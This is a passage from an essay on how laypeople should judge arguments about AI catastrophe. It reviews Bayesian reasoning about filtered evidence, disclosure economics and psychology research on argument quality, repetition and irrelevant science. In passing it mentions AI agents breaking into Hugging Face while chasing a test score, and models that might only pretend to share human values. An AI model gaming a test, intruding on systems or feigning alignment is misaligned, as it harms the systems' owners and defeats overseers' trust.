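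The source's reliability enters the calculation in the same way. Suppose an honest source would report a finding 80% of the time if a claim is true and 20% if it is false, while a dishonest one would report it 80% of the time regardless. A report from a source known to be honest has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the reader thinks the source is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, the chance of the report averages 80% if the claim is true and 50% if it is false, so the ratio falls to 1.6. A weaker finding, with a ratio of 1.33 from an honest source, would fall only to 1.14, so doubts about a source weaken strong evidence most. In two experiments, Hahn and colleagues found that people's judgements roughly follow this pattern, with content and source multiplying each other's effect.

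### What the advocate leaves out

An honest advocate can still weaken the evidence by choosing what to show. Suppose an advocate writes ten drafts of a case and publishes the best. Each draft has a 40% chance of convincing our reader if the claim is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. A draft picked at random would have a ratio of 2 and take her from 5% to 9.5%. But she sees a convincing draft if any of the ten would convince her. The chance of that is 99.4% if the claim is true (1 − 0.6¹⁰) and 89.3% if it is false (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The ratio falls to about 1.1, so she should go from 5% to only 5.5%.

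If even the best of ten drafts fails to convince her, the ratio is 0.6 to 10.7, or about 1 to 18, and she should drop from 5% to 0.3%. A weak case is strong evidence against the claim when the person making it had ten chances to produce a good one. She would learn more by reading all ten drafts. Finding four of them convincing would take her to 13%, and finding two convincing would take her down to 2%.

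Ten drafts of one argument overlap a good deal, so in practice the damage would be smaller than this. But readers also select, by passing on the essays that convinced them. An essay that reaches a layperson has usually been chosen over many others that she never saw. This would happen even if every author published a first draft and believed every word of it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose own case for AI doom is among those laypeople now have to judge, described the general problem in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* He imagines a coin that is equally likely to be biased towards heads or towards tails, and that lands on its favored side two times in three. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. He argues that the right conclusion about the coin's bias could be almost anything, depending on why the speaker mentioned those flips.

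The arithmetic supports his point. Each head doubles the odds in favour of a heads bias, and each tail halves them. The same true sentence gives the listener a different probability of a heads bias depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker chose those three flips before tossing the coin, the odds are 8 to 1 and the probability is 89%. If the speaker always lists every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6%. If the speaker wants people to believe in a heads bias and names three heads whenever there are at least three, the probability is 59%, because at least three heads come up 99.7% of the time with a heads-biased coin and 70% of the time with the other.

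Yudkowsky also warns against using this as an excuse to dismiss any argument you dislike. If you already know a dispute well, you have probably heard your own side's best points, so an opponent's one-sided case gives you no reason to imagine hidden facts in your favour. The facts in the opponent's case still count. A layperson who picks up a book on AI risk is usually hearing only one side of the argument, and for the first time, so they have much more reason to be suspicious.

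### Sceptical listeners and competing advocates

Economists are more optimistic about learning from interested parties. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analyses a seller who can hide facts about a product but can't lie about them, and a buyer who can tell when he is hiding something. Suppose the product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5. A seller with a 5 will prove it. The buyer can then infer that a silent seller has at most a 4, so a seller with a 4 does better to prove it too. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then a 2, so only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain by speaking. A buyer who assumes the worst about anything left unsaid therefore learns the product's true quality.

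Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's many observations. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. This seems a good description of a reader with one free evening and an advocate with twenty years of material. The sceptical reader isn't fooled, though she learns less than if she could see everything, and she needs to know roughly how much material exists. Milgrom sets aside the harder case in which the buyer can't check how much the salesman knows. Someone new to AI risk is closer to that position, because they can't tell whether an author's silence on some point is suspicious or normal.

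Real listeners aren't this sceptical. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, had 324 people play a version of Milgrom's game for 45 rounds. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or stay silent. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more for higher guesses, and receivers for more accurate ones. Senders reported 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time, but 1s only 11% of the time. In theory, receivers should have guessed 1 when the sender stayed silent, but without feedback they guessed about 2.25 on average.

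Receivers were too trusting even given what senders actually did. In extra sessions with numbers up to 10, receivers guessed 3.4 on average when senders stayed silent, but the hidden numbers averaged 2.6. The gap appeared even when people switched between the two roles, so they kept showing as receivers the same trust they exploited as senders. Learning the true number after every round helped, lowering the average guess in the main game to 1.9, but nobody can give readers of AI risk arguments that kind of feedback.

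Competition between advocates might make up for some of this. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the idea that rival parties will between them bring out all the relevant facts. They found that a sophisticated and well-informed listener may not need competition, and that competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or ill-informed one. But a listener can manage with less knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because, as Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarise the result in *Competition in Persuasion*, all the relevant facts come out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

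Gentzkow and Kamenica also show how competition can fail to inform people. In their example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work. If both companies reveal how well their drugs work, each gets 34% of the market. If neither does, each gets 25%. But if only one does, it gets 20% and its rival gets 40%, so both stay silent and patients learn nothing. If each company could also publish the truth about its rival's drug, each would do so, and patients would learn about both.

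Adding an opponent can even make things worse. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) examines cases where presenting evidence is expensive, as it is in a lawsuit. A party with moderately good evidence knows that if it stays silent, the listener will think its evidence is worse than it is. If nobody else is going to speak, it might spend the money to correct that impression. If another party is going to speak, the first can expect that party to move the listener towards the truth anyway, so it has less reason to spend the money. This happens even when the two are opponents, and the listener can end up knowing less with both than with one. When hiding evidence is penalised instead, because discovery brings a fine or a ruined reputation, an extra party makes the others disclose more and always helps the listener.

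The debate about AI risk meets some of these conditions. The two sides want people to believe opposite conclusions, and unlike the drug companies in the example, critics like Katja Grace can attack the other side's case as well as present their own. That gives a layperson good reason to read the critics and the replies to them. But all these models concern evidence that a listener can verify once somebody produces it. Nobody can produce verifiable proof of how likely AI systems are to seek power, and on questions like that a second advocate may only give the reader a second argument she can't rebut.

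### The dogmatism paradox

Deciding in advance to give an argument little weight can sound like refusing to learn. Saul Kripke presented a paradox about this in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972, and Gilbert Harman published it the next year. If I know something is true, I know that any evidence against it is misleading, and I should disregard evidence I know to be misleading. So once I know something, I can disregard all future evidence against it.

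The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates the absurdity with a parked car. I know my car is in the car park. Doug, a reliable colleague, tells me he saw a car just like mine being towed. The argument above lets me dismiss Doug's report as misleading, then the towing company's phone call, and then the empty space where I left the car.

Harman answered that new evidence can destroy the knowledge that was supposed to justify ignoring it. Before Doug spoke, I knew where my car was. Afterwards I may no longer know, in which case I can't dismiss his report as misleading. Most philosophers accepted this answer, although it leaves awkward cases. If I know that a coin is fair, a modest run of heads may not destroy that knowledge, but ignoring the run completely still seems dogmatic. The answer also doesn't cover a strategy Kripke noticed, in which a quick-thinking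 dogmatist avoids meeting contrary evidence in the first place.

Unlike the dogmatist, who discounts an argument because he thinks its conclusion is false, someone might discount it because of her own poor record with arguments of that kind. They convince her about equally often whether or not they are right, and she could discover this without having any view on the conclusion. The encyclopedia describes a similar case, in which an auditor has good grounds to expect a biased list of facts and can set the list aside when it arrives. Those grounds come from experience of the people compiling the list, and further experience could overturn them.

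The two policies also lead to different behaviour. A reader who relies on her record must discount arguments against AI catastrophe as heavily as arguments for it, if they are equally hard for her to judge. She must still consider other kinds of evidence, such as a successful prediction or specialists changing their minds. She should also trust her judgement more if a fair test shows that it is better than she thought.

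Parts of Alexander's policy do go too far. Refusing to admit the slightest possibility that a theorist is right amounts to a prior of zero, which no evidence could raise, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Alexander also resembles Kripke's quick-thinking dogmatist when he says he just doesn't want to hear about new theories of the Bronze Age. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that gathering more evidence is the best policy on average if it takes no time, effort or money. The philosopher Bob Beddor has since used that result to argue that it is never rational to plan to avoid counterevidence.

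Alexander still has a point. Good's result assumes that people respond correctly to what they learn, and Alexander says he doesn't. Suppose an argument deserves a likelihood ratio of 1.33, but it is so vivid that our reader reacts as if the ratio were 20. She will go from 5% to 51% when she should have stopped at 6.6%, so she would have been closer to the right answer if she hadn't read it. Reading also takes time. But these are reasons for a particular person to skip a particular book, and they disappear if she can read it and still keep her estimate near 6.6%.

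### Arguments that show you something

So far we have treated the reader like an instrument that lights up when an argument convinces her. A natural objection is that she can also check the argument's steps herself. Suppose someone believes that 91 is prime, and a friend points out that 7 times 13 is 91. She can do the multiplication and see that 91 isn't prime, without asking how often arithmetical arguments have misled her or whether her friend tried nine other arguments first.

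This is a good objection to treating all arguments alike, but Bayes' rule still applies. The multiplication is decisive because she would almost never be convinced of a false claim of this kind after checking it, so the ratio is enormous. Longer proofs are less secure. If a proof has fifty steps and she has a 99% chance of being right about each, the chance that she has made no mistake is only about 60%.

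Outside mathematics, it helps to ask which parts of an argument she can check in this way. In Yudkowsky's discussion of filtered evidence, an advocate tries to sell a box that may contain a diamond, and mentions only the signs that it does. A buyer who can examine the box can add up all the signs, including those the advocate left out, so the advocate's motives no longer matter much. The same goes for the car owner who opens the bonnet and finds that the engine has a chain and no belt. In both cases someone finds a fact because of an argument, and the fact is her reason to change her estimate. She shouldn't then change it again because the argument felt convincing.

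Some of the case for AI catastrophe can be checked directly. A reader who hears that AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 can look up the investigation, and if the account holds up, it doesn't matter how gullible she is about philosophy or how much the person who told her wanted to alarm her. She might also check Grace's point about the word "goal" by rereading the original argument and watching for the change of meaning. Checking a fact doesn't reveal which other facts the advocate left out, so she would need to look for those as well. She still has to decide how much evidence a break-in by agents chasing a test score provides about AI systems taking permanent control from humanity. She can't look that up, so she has to rely on her own sense of what follows from what, and her record with similar arguments becomes relevant again.

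## Can lay readers tell strong arguments from weak ones?

Few people keep track of how often bad arguments have convinced them. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested this in groups by giving people good and bad arguments and comparing how much each kind persuades them. Most of the participants have been students, and the arguments have often been about university exams. At first sight, the results are encouraging for laypeople who hope to judge the case for AI catastrophe themselves.

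### Two routes to persuasion

Much of this research tests the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. "Elaboration" is their word for thinking about the arguments in a message. Readers who are both motivated and able to do this take what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. They examine the arguments and are persuaded if their own thoughts about the message are mostly favourable. Readers who lack either motivation or ability take the peripheral route and rely on cues, such as the speaker's credentials or the number of arguments. The routes are two ends of a scale, and most people do a bit of both.

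Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* describes a 1981 experiment in which Petty, Cacioppo and a colleague had 145 undergraduates listen to a speech in favour of compulsory final exams. Some students heard that the exams would start the next year, and others that they would start in ten years. The arguments were either strong or weak, and the speaker was supposedly either a Princeton professor or a local high-school student. Strong arguments swayed the students who might have to sit the exam, whoever the speaker was. The other students went along with the professor and largely ignored the quality of the arguments.

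Later studies mostly had similar results. In 2015 Christopher Carpenter pooled 134 results from experiments of this type. Strong arguments had a bigger advantage over weak ones when people thought hard about the message, as the theory predicts.

The theory is less reassuring about someone reading about AI for the first time. She may be highly motivated, since the warnings concern her own life, but her ability to assess the arguments depends partly on prior knowledge, which a layperson usually lacks. Simply Psychology gives the example of a juror who wants to follow a scientific witness but can't understand the jargon, and ends up judging the witness's credentials or confidence. A reader trying to assess an argument directly could end up relying on similar proxies, and would probably still report that the argument convinced her.

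Being hard to follow can also help a bad argument. People tend to silently raise objections to a weak message, and experimenters have found that moderate distraction can make such a message more persuasive by interrupting those objections. Keeping track of a dozen unfamiliar terms may well have a similar effect.

### How the experiments defined a strong argument

Petty and Cacioppo tested arguments on people beforehand to choose strong and weak ones for their experiments. They called a message strong if people who thought about it carefully had mostly favourable thoughts, and weak if those thoughts were mostly unfavourable. They then found that strong arguments persuaded people who thought carefully more than weak ones did.

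In *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objects to defining the quality of an argument this way. Elsewhere he compares the result to discovering that bachelors are unmarried. If the strong arguments had failed to persuade careful readers, the researchers would have concluded that they had chosen the wrong arguments or that the readers weren't being careful. So no result could have shown that careful readers fall for bad reasoning. Petty and Cacioppo acknowledged that they had ignored what makes some arguments cogent and others specious.

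Some findings are still informative despite this objection. The definition only covers people who are thinking carefully, so it doesn't guarantee the finding that the gap between strong and weak arguments shrinks when people aren't. The experiments also show that readers agree with each other, because arguments that were well received in the trial run were well received again by different people. But readers can agree and all be wrong. Velikovsky's account of ancient history seemed obviously correct to the young Alexander, who was certainly paying attention. If most careful readers had reacted as he did, it would have counted as a strong argument under this definition.

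O'Keefe still thought the most likely explanation was that people respond to quality. When he read the arguments himself, the ones labelled strong looked better to him, because their evidence was more relevant and their sources had less to gain. But to show that people respond to quality, researchers would need a standard of quality that doesn't depend on whom the argument persuades.

### Whether it would be good and whether it would happen

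An argument for a policy usually claims both that the policy would have some consequence and that the consequence would be good. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, pointed out that the earlier experiments had not separated these two claims. They asked people to rate Petty and Cacioppo's arguments on each one. People rated the consequences in the strong arguments as more desirable than those in the weak ones, but no more probable. One of the strong arguments was that the exam would lead to higher starting salaries, and one of the weak ones was that it would make students more anxious, so people could prefer the first without any skill in judging evidence.

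The people in Areni and Lutz's experiment missed real flaws in the weak arguments. In a Dutch study, *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002), two judges, one of whom taught argumentation, assessed all 18 arguments using a list of critical questions, such as whether anything else could explain the result. About 25% of their answers counted against the weak arguments, compared with 3% for the strong ones. More than half of the unfavourable answers for the weak arguments concerned how well the evidence supported the claim.

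The Dutch researchers then ran their own experiment with 60 students at the University of Nijmegen. Every student read that a proposed oral exam would lead to better grades, better teachers and higher starting salaries. Only the support for these claims varied. In the strong version, grades had risen by 34% at a university that introduced the exam. The weak version added that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period, which could easily explain the rise. For the improvement in teaching, the strong version cited the education ministry, while the weak one cited a teacher. For salaries, the strong version gave examples from two universities, and the weak one gave a single example from a hotel and catering school.

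The better evidence made no detectable difference to the students' attitudes, even among those who had read that their own university would introduce the exam the following year. The students also had three minutes to write down their thoughts about the proposal, and only 2 of the 302 thoughts mentioned any of the flaws. Half the students had read the strong version, which had no planted flaws, so the rate among the rest was about 2 in 150. Some students may have noticed a flaw without writing it down.

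Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, followed this up by varying both the desirability of the consequences and the quality of the support. More desirable consequences made the text more persuasive but better support didn't, whether or not the topic mattered to the reader. They suggest that weaknesses in support are harder to see. That seems right, since a reader reacts to "more anxiety" as soon as she reads it, but to object to the tutorials she has to think of a rival explanation for the grades.

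In *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020), Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders examined the weak arguments that researchers had used in studies. Some described smaller benefits than the strong arguments did. Others described consequences that readers wouldn't care about, and some described consequences that readers would dislike, which made them arguments against the proposal. Carpenter's pooled finding that careful readers reject weak arguments therefore partly reflects people liking a policy less after hearing something bad about it, which is sensible but different from spotting unsound reasoning.

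It also wouldn't help much with AI. Almost everybody agrees that human extinction would be terrible, but people disagree about how likely AI is to cause it. That is a question of support, the part of an argument that the Dutch students overlooked.

### Experiments with better and worse evidence

Lay readers do better in more recent experiments, in which researchers use rules from argumentation theory to decide which evidence is better. In one from 2024, 237 Americans and 231 Britons rated how probable they found claims such as that playing computer games improves people's sense of direction. Some claims came with a statistic, either strong (games had helped 78% of 314 people) or weak (35% of 46 people). Others came with the opinion of a professor, who specialised in games in the strong version and in linguistics in the weak one. A few came with no evidence, as a baseline.

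Across both countries, strong evidence raised belief by 0.32 points on a five-point scale and weak evidence raised it by 0.15. The difference was clear among the British, with a partial eta squared of 0.10. (This measures the share of variation that an effect accounts for once other effects are set aside, and 0.10 is usually considered medium-sized.) It was larger for statistics than for professors. Among the Americans, the difference was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant. The Americans did recognize the weaker evidence, rating the relevant professors 3.7 out of 5 for expertise and the irrelevant ones 2.8, but this had little effect on what they believed. The researchers could not find a cultural reason for this, and it may have been chance.

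They then pooled their results with those of similar experiments in France, Germany, India, the Netherlands and Turkey. Across 26 comparisons, the average correlation between the quality of the evidence and belief in the claim was 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.25. This is good evidence that ordinary readers do better than chance. An experiment with 30 people reading each version would detect an effect of this size only about one time in three, which may explain why the Dutch students showed no effect.

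A correlation of 0.20 means that readers discriminate only weakly, however. If one person rates a claim with good evidence and another rates a claim with poor evidence, the first rating will be higher about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. We can also convert the correlation into a rough likelihood ratio. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve, and a reader counts as convinced if her rating is above the midpoint between the average ratings for good and poor evidence. Good evidence then convinces her 58% of the time and poor evidence 42%, a ratio of 1.4. If she initially gave AI catastrophe a 5% chance and could judge the case for it exactly this well, being convinced should raise her estimate to just under 7%.

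That figure probably understates people's ability slightly. The poor evidence in these experiments was still evidence (a linguistics professor may know something about games), so it was reasonable to believe a claim slightly more after hearing it. People also do better when asked to judge the argument rather than the claim. Fifty-eight Finnish volunteers made very few errors when sorting short arguments into strong and weak. One of the weak arguments was that petting cats relieves stress, so cat owners must be more easygoing than other people.

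The difference may lie in what people think to ask. Schellens, Šorm and colleagues interviewed people with no training in argumentation about why they ranked some arguments above others, and found that they used several of the criteria logicians recommend. But research on how people read arguments suggests that, unprompted, they mostly ask whether the premises are believable and seldom ask whether the premises support the conclusion. They get better at this when asked to rate the two separately. Grace's objection about the word "goal" concerns the second question, because each premise sounds right and the problem is in how they combine.

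### Who judges well

Individual readers differ from the average, and Alexander always meant his advice to depend on how well someone judges arguments. Svedholm-Häkkinen, Hietanen and Baron (2024), in *Individual differences in argument strength discrimination*, tested 278 people in Finland on four types of argument, including analogies and appeals to authority. People who judged one type well tended to judge the others well, so this seems to be a single general ability. It was higher in people who like to think analytically and slightly higher in people with more education.

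People's ability to tell strong arguments from weak ones was unrelated to how much mental effort they reported, and it was lower in those who were overconfident. So neither working hard at an argument nor feeling sure about it shows that a reader has judged it well. Similarly, the Finnish volunteers who were told to think carefully as they sorted arguments about cats took longer but were not noticeably more accurate. However, the volunteers already made so few mistakes that they had little room to improve, and careful thought could matter more with harder material.

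Specialists seem to judge arguments better than lay readers do. Muenchow, Richter and colleagues cite an experiment in which psychological scientists were better than first-year psychology students at judging the plausibility of informal arguments and at detecting fallacies. Scientific training may have taught the scientists these skills, or people who already had them may have been more likely to become scientists. Either way, a layperson has reason to doubt that she would see the same flaws in an argument as a researcher.

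### The pull of what readers already believe

The researchers chose the claims about computer games by testing 50 claims in advance and keeping ones that people found neither likely nor unlikely, because strong opinions would have affected how people judged the evidence.

In the three experiments in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, people first gave their views on eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and later rated an argument for each. They rated good arguments above bad ones, but they also preferred arguments for claims they already believed. At its largest, the effect of belief was bigger than the effect of quality. In the last experiment, people even rated self-contradictory arguments above arguments that appealed to an authority.

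Other experiments have found that people's existing views affect how they judge arguments. In *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026), 840 British adults rated arguments about immigration, and their ratings of the same arguments differed depending on which side they supported. *On being drawn to different types of arguments* (2025) reports that people made more errors when an argument's strength conflicted with their beliefs.

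It can be reasonable to judge an argument by its conclusion. A reader who has excellent grounds to reject the conclusion should suspect that one of the premises is false, even if she can't say which. But her verdict on the argument then already reflects her prior belief. If she uses that verdict to adjust her belief, she counts the prior belief twice and becomes more certain of what she already thought. Two people who initially put the chance of AI catastrophe at 1% and 50% could read the same essay, each judge it this way, and end up further apart.

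Someone who finds the idea of a hostile AI absurd may also mistake her reaction for epistemic learned helplessness, when she has judged the arguments mostly by how absurd their conclusion seems.

### Judging other people's arguments

The most optimistic account of lay reasoning comes from Mercier, a psychologist who developed it with Dan Sperber. They hold that people reason mainly to argue with each other. People are careless when they produce arguments, because they are looking for anything that supports their side, but much more demanding when they evaluate someone else's. More disagreement therefore gives better results, they think, because people then spend more time evaluating arguments, which they do well.

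Puzzles provide some of the best support for this. In a well-known one, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people answer that we can't tell, because we don't know whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes either way. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she isn't married, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

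Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and others gave people problems like this and then showed them arguments against their answers. Many people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, while hardly anyone switched to a wrong one. In a study of groups, they found that good arguments explained agreement on correct answers better than speakers' confidence did. These lay readers had no special training in logic, and they told good arguments from bad ones far better than a correlation of 0.20 would imply.

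But a person who hears the argument about Linda can check every step herself in a few seconds, much as she could check that 7 times 13 is 91. Few people who follow the argument go back to their old answer, and there is no equally good argument for the wrong one. When an argument settles a question this way, one person with the right answer can persuade the others. People who argue professionally have disagreed about AI catastrophe for years, and no argument on either side has settled the question.

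If Mercier is right that we are hardest on arguments we disagree with, someone who doubts that AI is dangerous will be a good critic of Yudkowsky and a poor critic of Narayanan and Kapoor. She would do better to discuss both sides' arguments with a friend who is worried about AI.

### From exam policy to AI

The experiments differ from a real encounter with AI risk arguments in several ways, and some of the differences give laypeople advantages that the experiments don't measure. The people in these studies usually read a paragraph or two about something they had no reason to look into, and they had nobody to ask. Someone who spends a month on AI risk can look up whether the Hugging Face attack happened, read Grace after Carlsmith, and go back to a step that seemed too quick.

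However, readers could spot the flaws in the experiments from the text alone, by thinking about the tutorials or about how little 46 people can prove. Some flaws in arguments about AI can be spotted the same way, and Grace found several. But often the question is whether a premise is true, such as whether training tends to produce systems that only pretend to share our values, and even a clever reader can't answer that by rereading the argument. Alexander had the same problem with Velikovsky, whose mistakes could be seen only by someone who knew some ancient history.

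The bad arguments were also much worse than the ones a layperson is likely to meet. Researchers made them bad on purpose, whereas a bad argument in a published book has usually been through years of objections and revision. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), a later review by O'Keefe, pools experiments on several good argumentative practices. Messages persuade slightly more people if they state their conclusion explicitly (a correlation of about 0.10), spell out the supporting argument (0.14), and refute objections instead of ignoring them (0.08). O'Keefe finds this reassuring because it means honest advocates needn't lose by arguing properly. But a competent author with a false theory can do all these things too. When both sides write this well, a reader can't learn much from the features that separate good arguments from bad in an experiment, and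 any remaining differences are in the parts she finds hardest to see.

Finally, to score anyone's judgement, a researcher needs to know which arguments are good. The Finnish team that tested the 58 volunteers began by writing 63 arguments meant to be fallacious and 57 meant to be reasonable, each a sentence or two long and about everyday matters. Three scholars of argumentation and philosophy then assessed them, and the team dropped any argument that even one scholar found difficult to assess, or that one judged fallacious and another reasonable. This removed ten of the fallacies and nearly half of the reasonable arguments (28). The volunteers' low error rate therefore applies to arguments that three experts agreed on and had no difficulty assessing. Carlsmith's premise 3 would not have passed this screening, since people who have studied it for years still disagree about whether the case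 for it is good.

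## Why do unsound explanations feel convincing?

A layperson who finishes an essay on AI risk usually has a feeling about whether it made sense, even if she never checked that the premises support the conclusion. That feeling depends partly on the quality of the reasoning, but also on features that a false theory can have as easily as a true one, such as familiar claims or references to the brain. The effects of these features are mostly small, and some shrank or disappeared when researchers repeated the experiments.

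### Ease and repetition

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in a statement or explanation. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether fluency affects belief by varying only the colour of the text. They showed 229 undergraduates statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others in paler colours. The students judged the paler statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones slightly more often. The difference was about 0.13 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call even 0.2 small.

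The effect of legibility on belief may be even smaller. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two similar studies run online. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours did make reading easier, but they were no more likely to believe them. A clear typeface therefore probably adds very little to the credibility of a popular book on AI.

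Repetition has much better support. In a typical experiment, people read a batch of statements and later judge the truth of a mixture of old and new ones. They tend to rate the old ones as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali et al., 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. An earlier review had found that 96% of studies reported a significant result, which was reason to be suspicious of this literature. After correcting for the inflated results of small studies, the meta-analysis estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

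The correlation of 0.20 between the quality of evidence and lay readers' belief comes to about 0.41 on the same scale. Having seen a claim before therefore seems to add roughly as much to its credibility as having good rather than poor evidence for it. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different statements and designs. Even so, it is a reason to be wary of judging a much-discussed subject by how convincing it sounds.

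In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. People believed the statements more the more often they saw them, but the second exposure increased belief the most.

In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what people already knew. Psychologists had assumed that it did so only when people had no idea whether a statement was true. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, a 2025 paper, complicates that result. Among 198 people, repetition raised belief by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for absurd ones. The results fitted a model in which people consult their knowledge first and rely on how easy a statement is to process only when they don't know enough to judge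 it. In a second experiment, 126 students saw a hint before each statement. Relevant hints made them much better at telling true statements from false ones, but did not reduce the effect of repetition.

Repetition also makes strange claims seem slightly truer. In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) showed 296 Americans conspiracy claims, such as that vaccines contain tiny devices for mind control, along with equally implausible trivia. A single earlier reading raised the average rating of the conspiracy claims from 2.83 to 2.91 on a six-point scale, and of the trivia from 2.80 to 2.95. An increase of 0.08 points is too small to change anyone's mind, but people who follow a controversy usually encounter its main claims more than once.

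Repetition would affect a reader of AI risk arguments only if she met the same claim more than once, within a text or across several, and was at least a little unsure about it. Claims like "it would copy itself elsewhere" and "it only predicts the next word" could qualify. Repetition may affect her even if she has already picked a side. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports that repetition also works on people who accept the opposite view. Nearly all this research uses single sentences, however, so we know less about whether repeating a claim makes a whole argument for it more convincing.

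### When ease is a good sign

Trusting what is easy to take in can be reasonable, because coherent arguments are easier to follow than muddled ones and true claims may well be repeated more often than false ones. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) proposed that people learn from experience that ease and truth go together. To test this, Unkelbach trained people on statements where the easily read ones tended to be false and the harder ones true. These people then judged repeated statements to be *less* true than new ones.

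Ease can therefore be evidence for a claim, but the reader can't tell what caused the ease just by feeling it. A claim might be familiar because three researchers reached it independently, or because she heard the same podcast three times. An essay might be easy to follow because its steps fit together, or because an editor cut a step that didn't fit. To tell the difference, she has to remember where she came across the claim or check whether the argument is missing a step. If she has done neither, the ease is weak evidence.

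### Irrelevant science

Readers can also be impressed by material they find hard. In 2008 the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues showed people findings from psychology, each with a good or a bad explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view and assume others know what they know. The bad one was that people make more mistakes about others' knowledge than about their own, which only restates the finding. Some versions also mentioned brain scans showing that frontal lobe circuits were involved. This added nothing, because we would expect some part of the brain to be involved whatever the explanation was.

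Weisberg's team tested 81 novices, 22 students from a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations on average. But the novices and students rated bad explanations more highly when those explanations included irrelevant neuroscience. The experts did not, and they found good explanations less satisfying when it was added.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, repeated the experiment online with 430 people. Neuroscience again raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, but they found no sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones, which had been an important part of the original result. Since 2008 they had also tested one of the explanations on 887 of their own students, who preferred the good explanation without the brain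 scans. Väth and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a real but mild effect on laypeople. Some related claims have less support. Farah and Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, found little evidence that pictures of brains are unusually persuasive.

Väth and colleagues were most struck by how little the quality of the explanation mattered. On a scale from −3 to 3, people gave the good explanations an average of 0.89 and the bad ones 0.20, even though the bad ones explained nothing. Some people who had worked in neuroscience for years gave bad explanations a 2 or 3. For lay readers, this insensitivity to quality seems a more serious problem than the added neuroscience, since it can help a bad explanation seem convincing even when nothing has been added to it.

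*Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, a 2015 follow-up by Weisberg and two colleagues, found that longer explanations were more satisfying and that neuroscience added to satisfaction separately from length. Comparing explanations side by side may help people recognise bad ones. In another of the follow-up experiments, summarised in *Idea Technology and Ideology*, people who compared a good explanation directly with a bad one generally chose the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience.

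The preference extends beyond brains. In *People Prefer Explanations That Refer to a More Fundamental Science*, Ammerman describes 2016 work by Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor, who found that people like explanations that refer to smaller parts or a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological, even when the reference is irrelevant. Mathematics may impress people in a similar way. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge two research abstracts, one of which had an extra sentence containing a meaningless equation. People with degrees in fields such as the humanities and social science tended to rate the abstract with the equation more highly, but people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not. The study used only two abstracts, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

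This would happen in a text about AI only if it included technical detail that doesn't support its argument. An alarming essay might describe how training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model, then assert that the model will want power without connecting the two. A dismissive one might point out that a chatbot only multiplies matrices. That is more or less true, and it describes the chatbot at a more basic level, but it doesn't establish whether the chatbot can break into a server. Human brains are only cells exchanging signals, and some people can break into servers.

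Carlsmith's multiplication is different because each number stands for a premise. A doom-probability formula with undefined terms would be closer to Eriksson's equation. One way to test a technical sentence is to delete it and ask whether the conclusion loses any support. This is easy for the matrices but harder for a detail about training, because a reader may need to know the field to see whether the detail matters.

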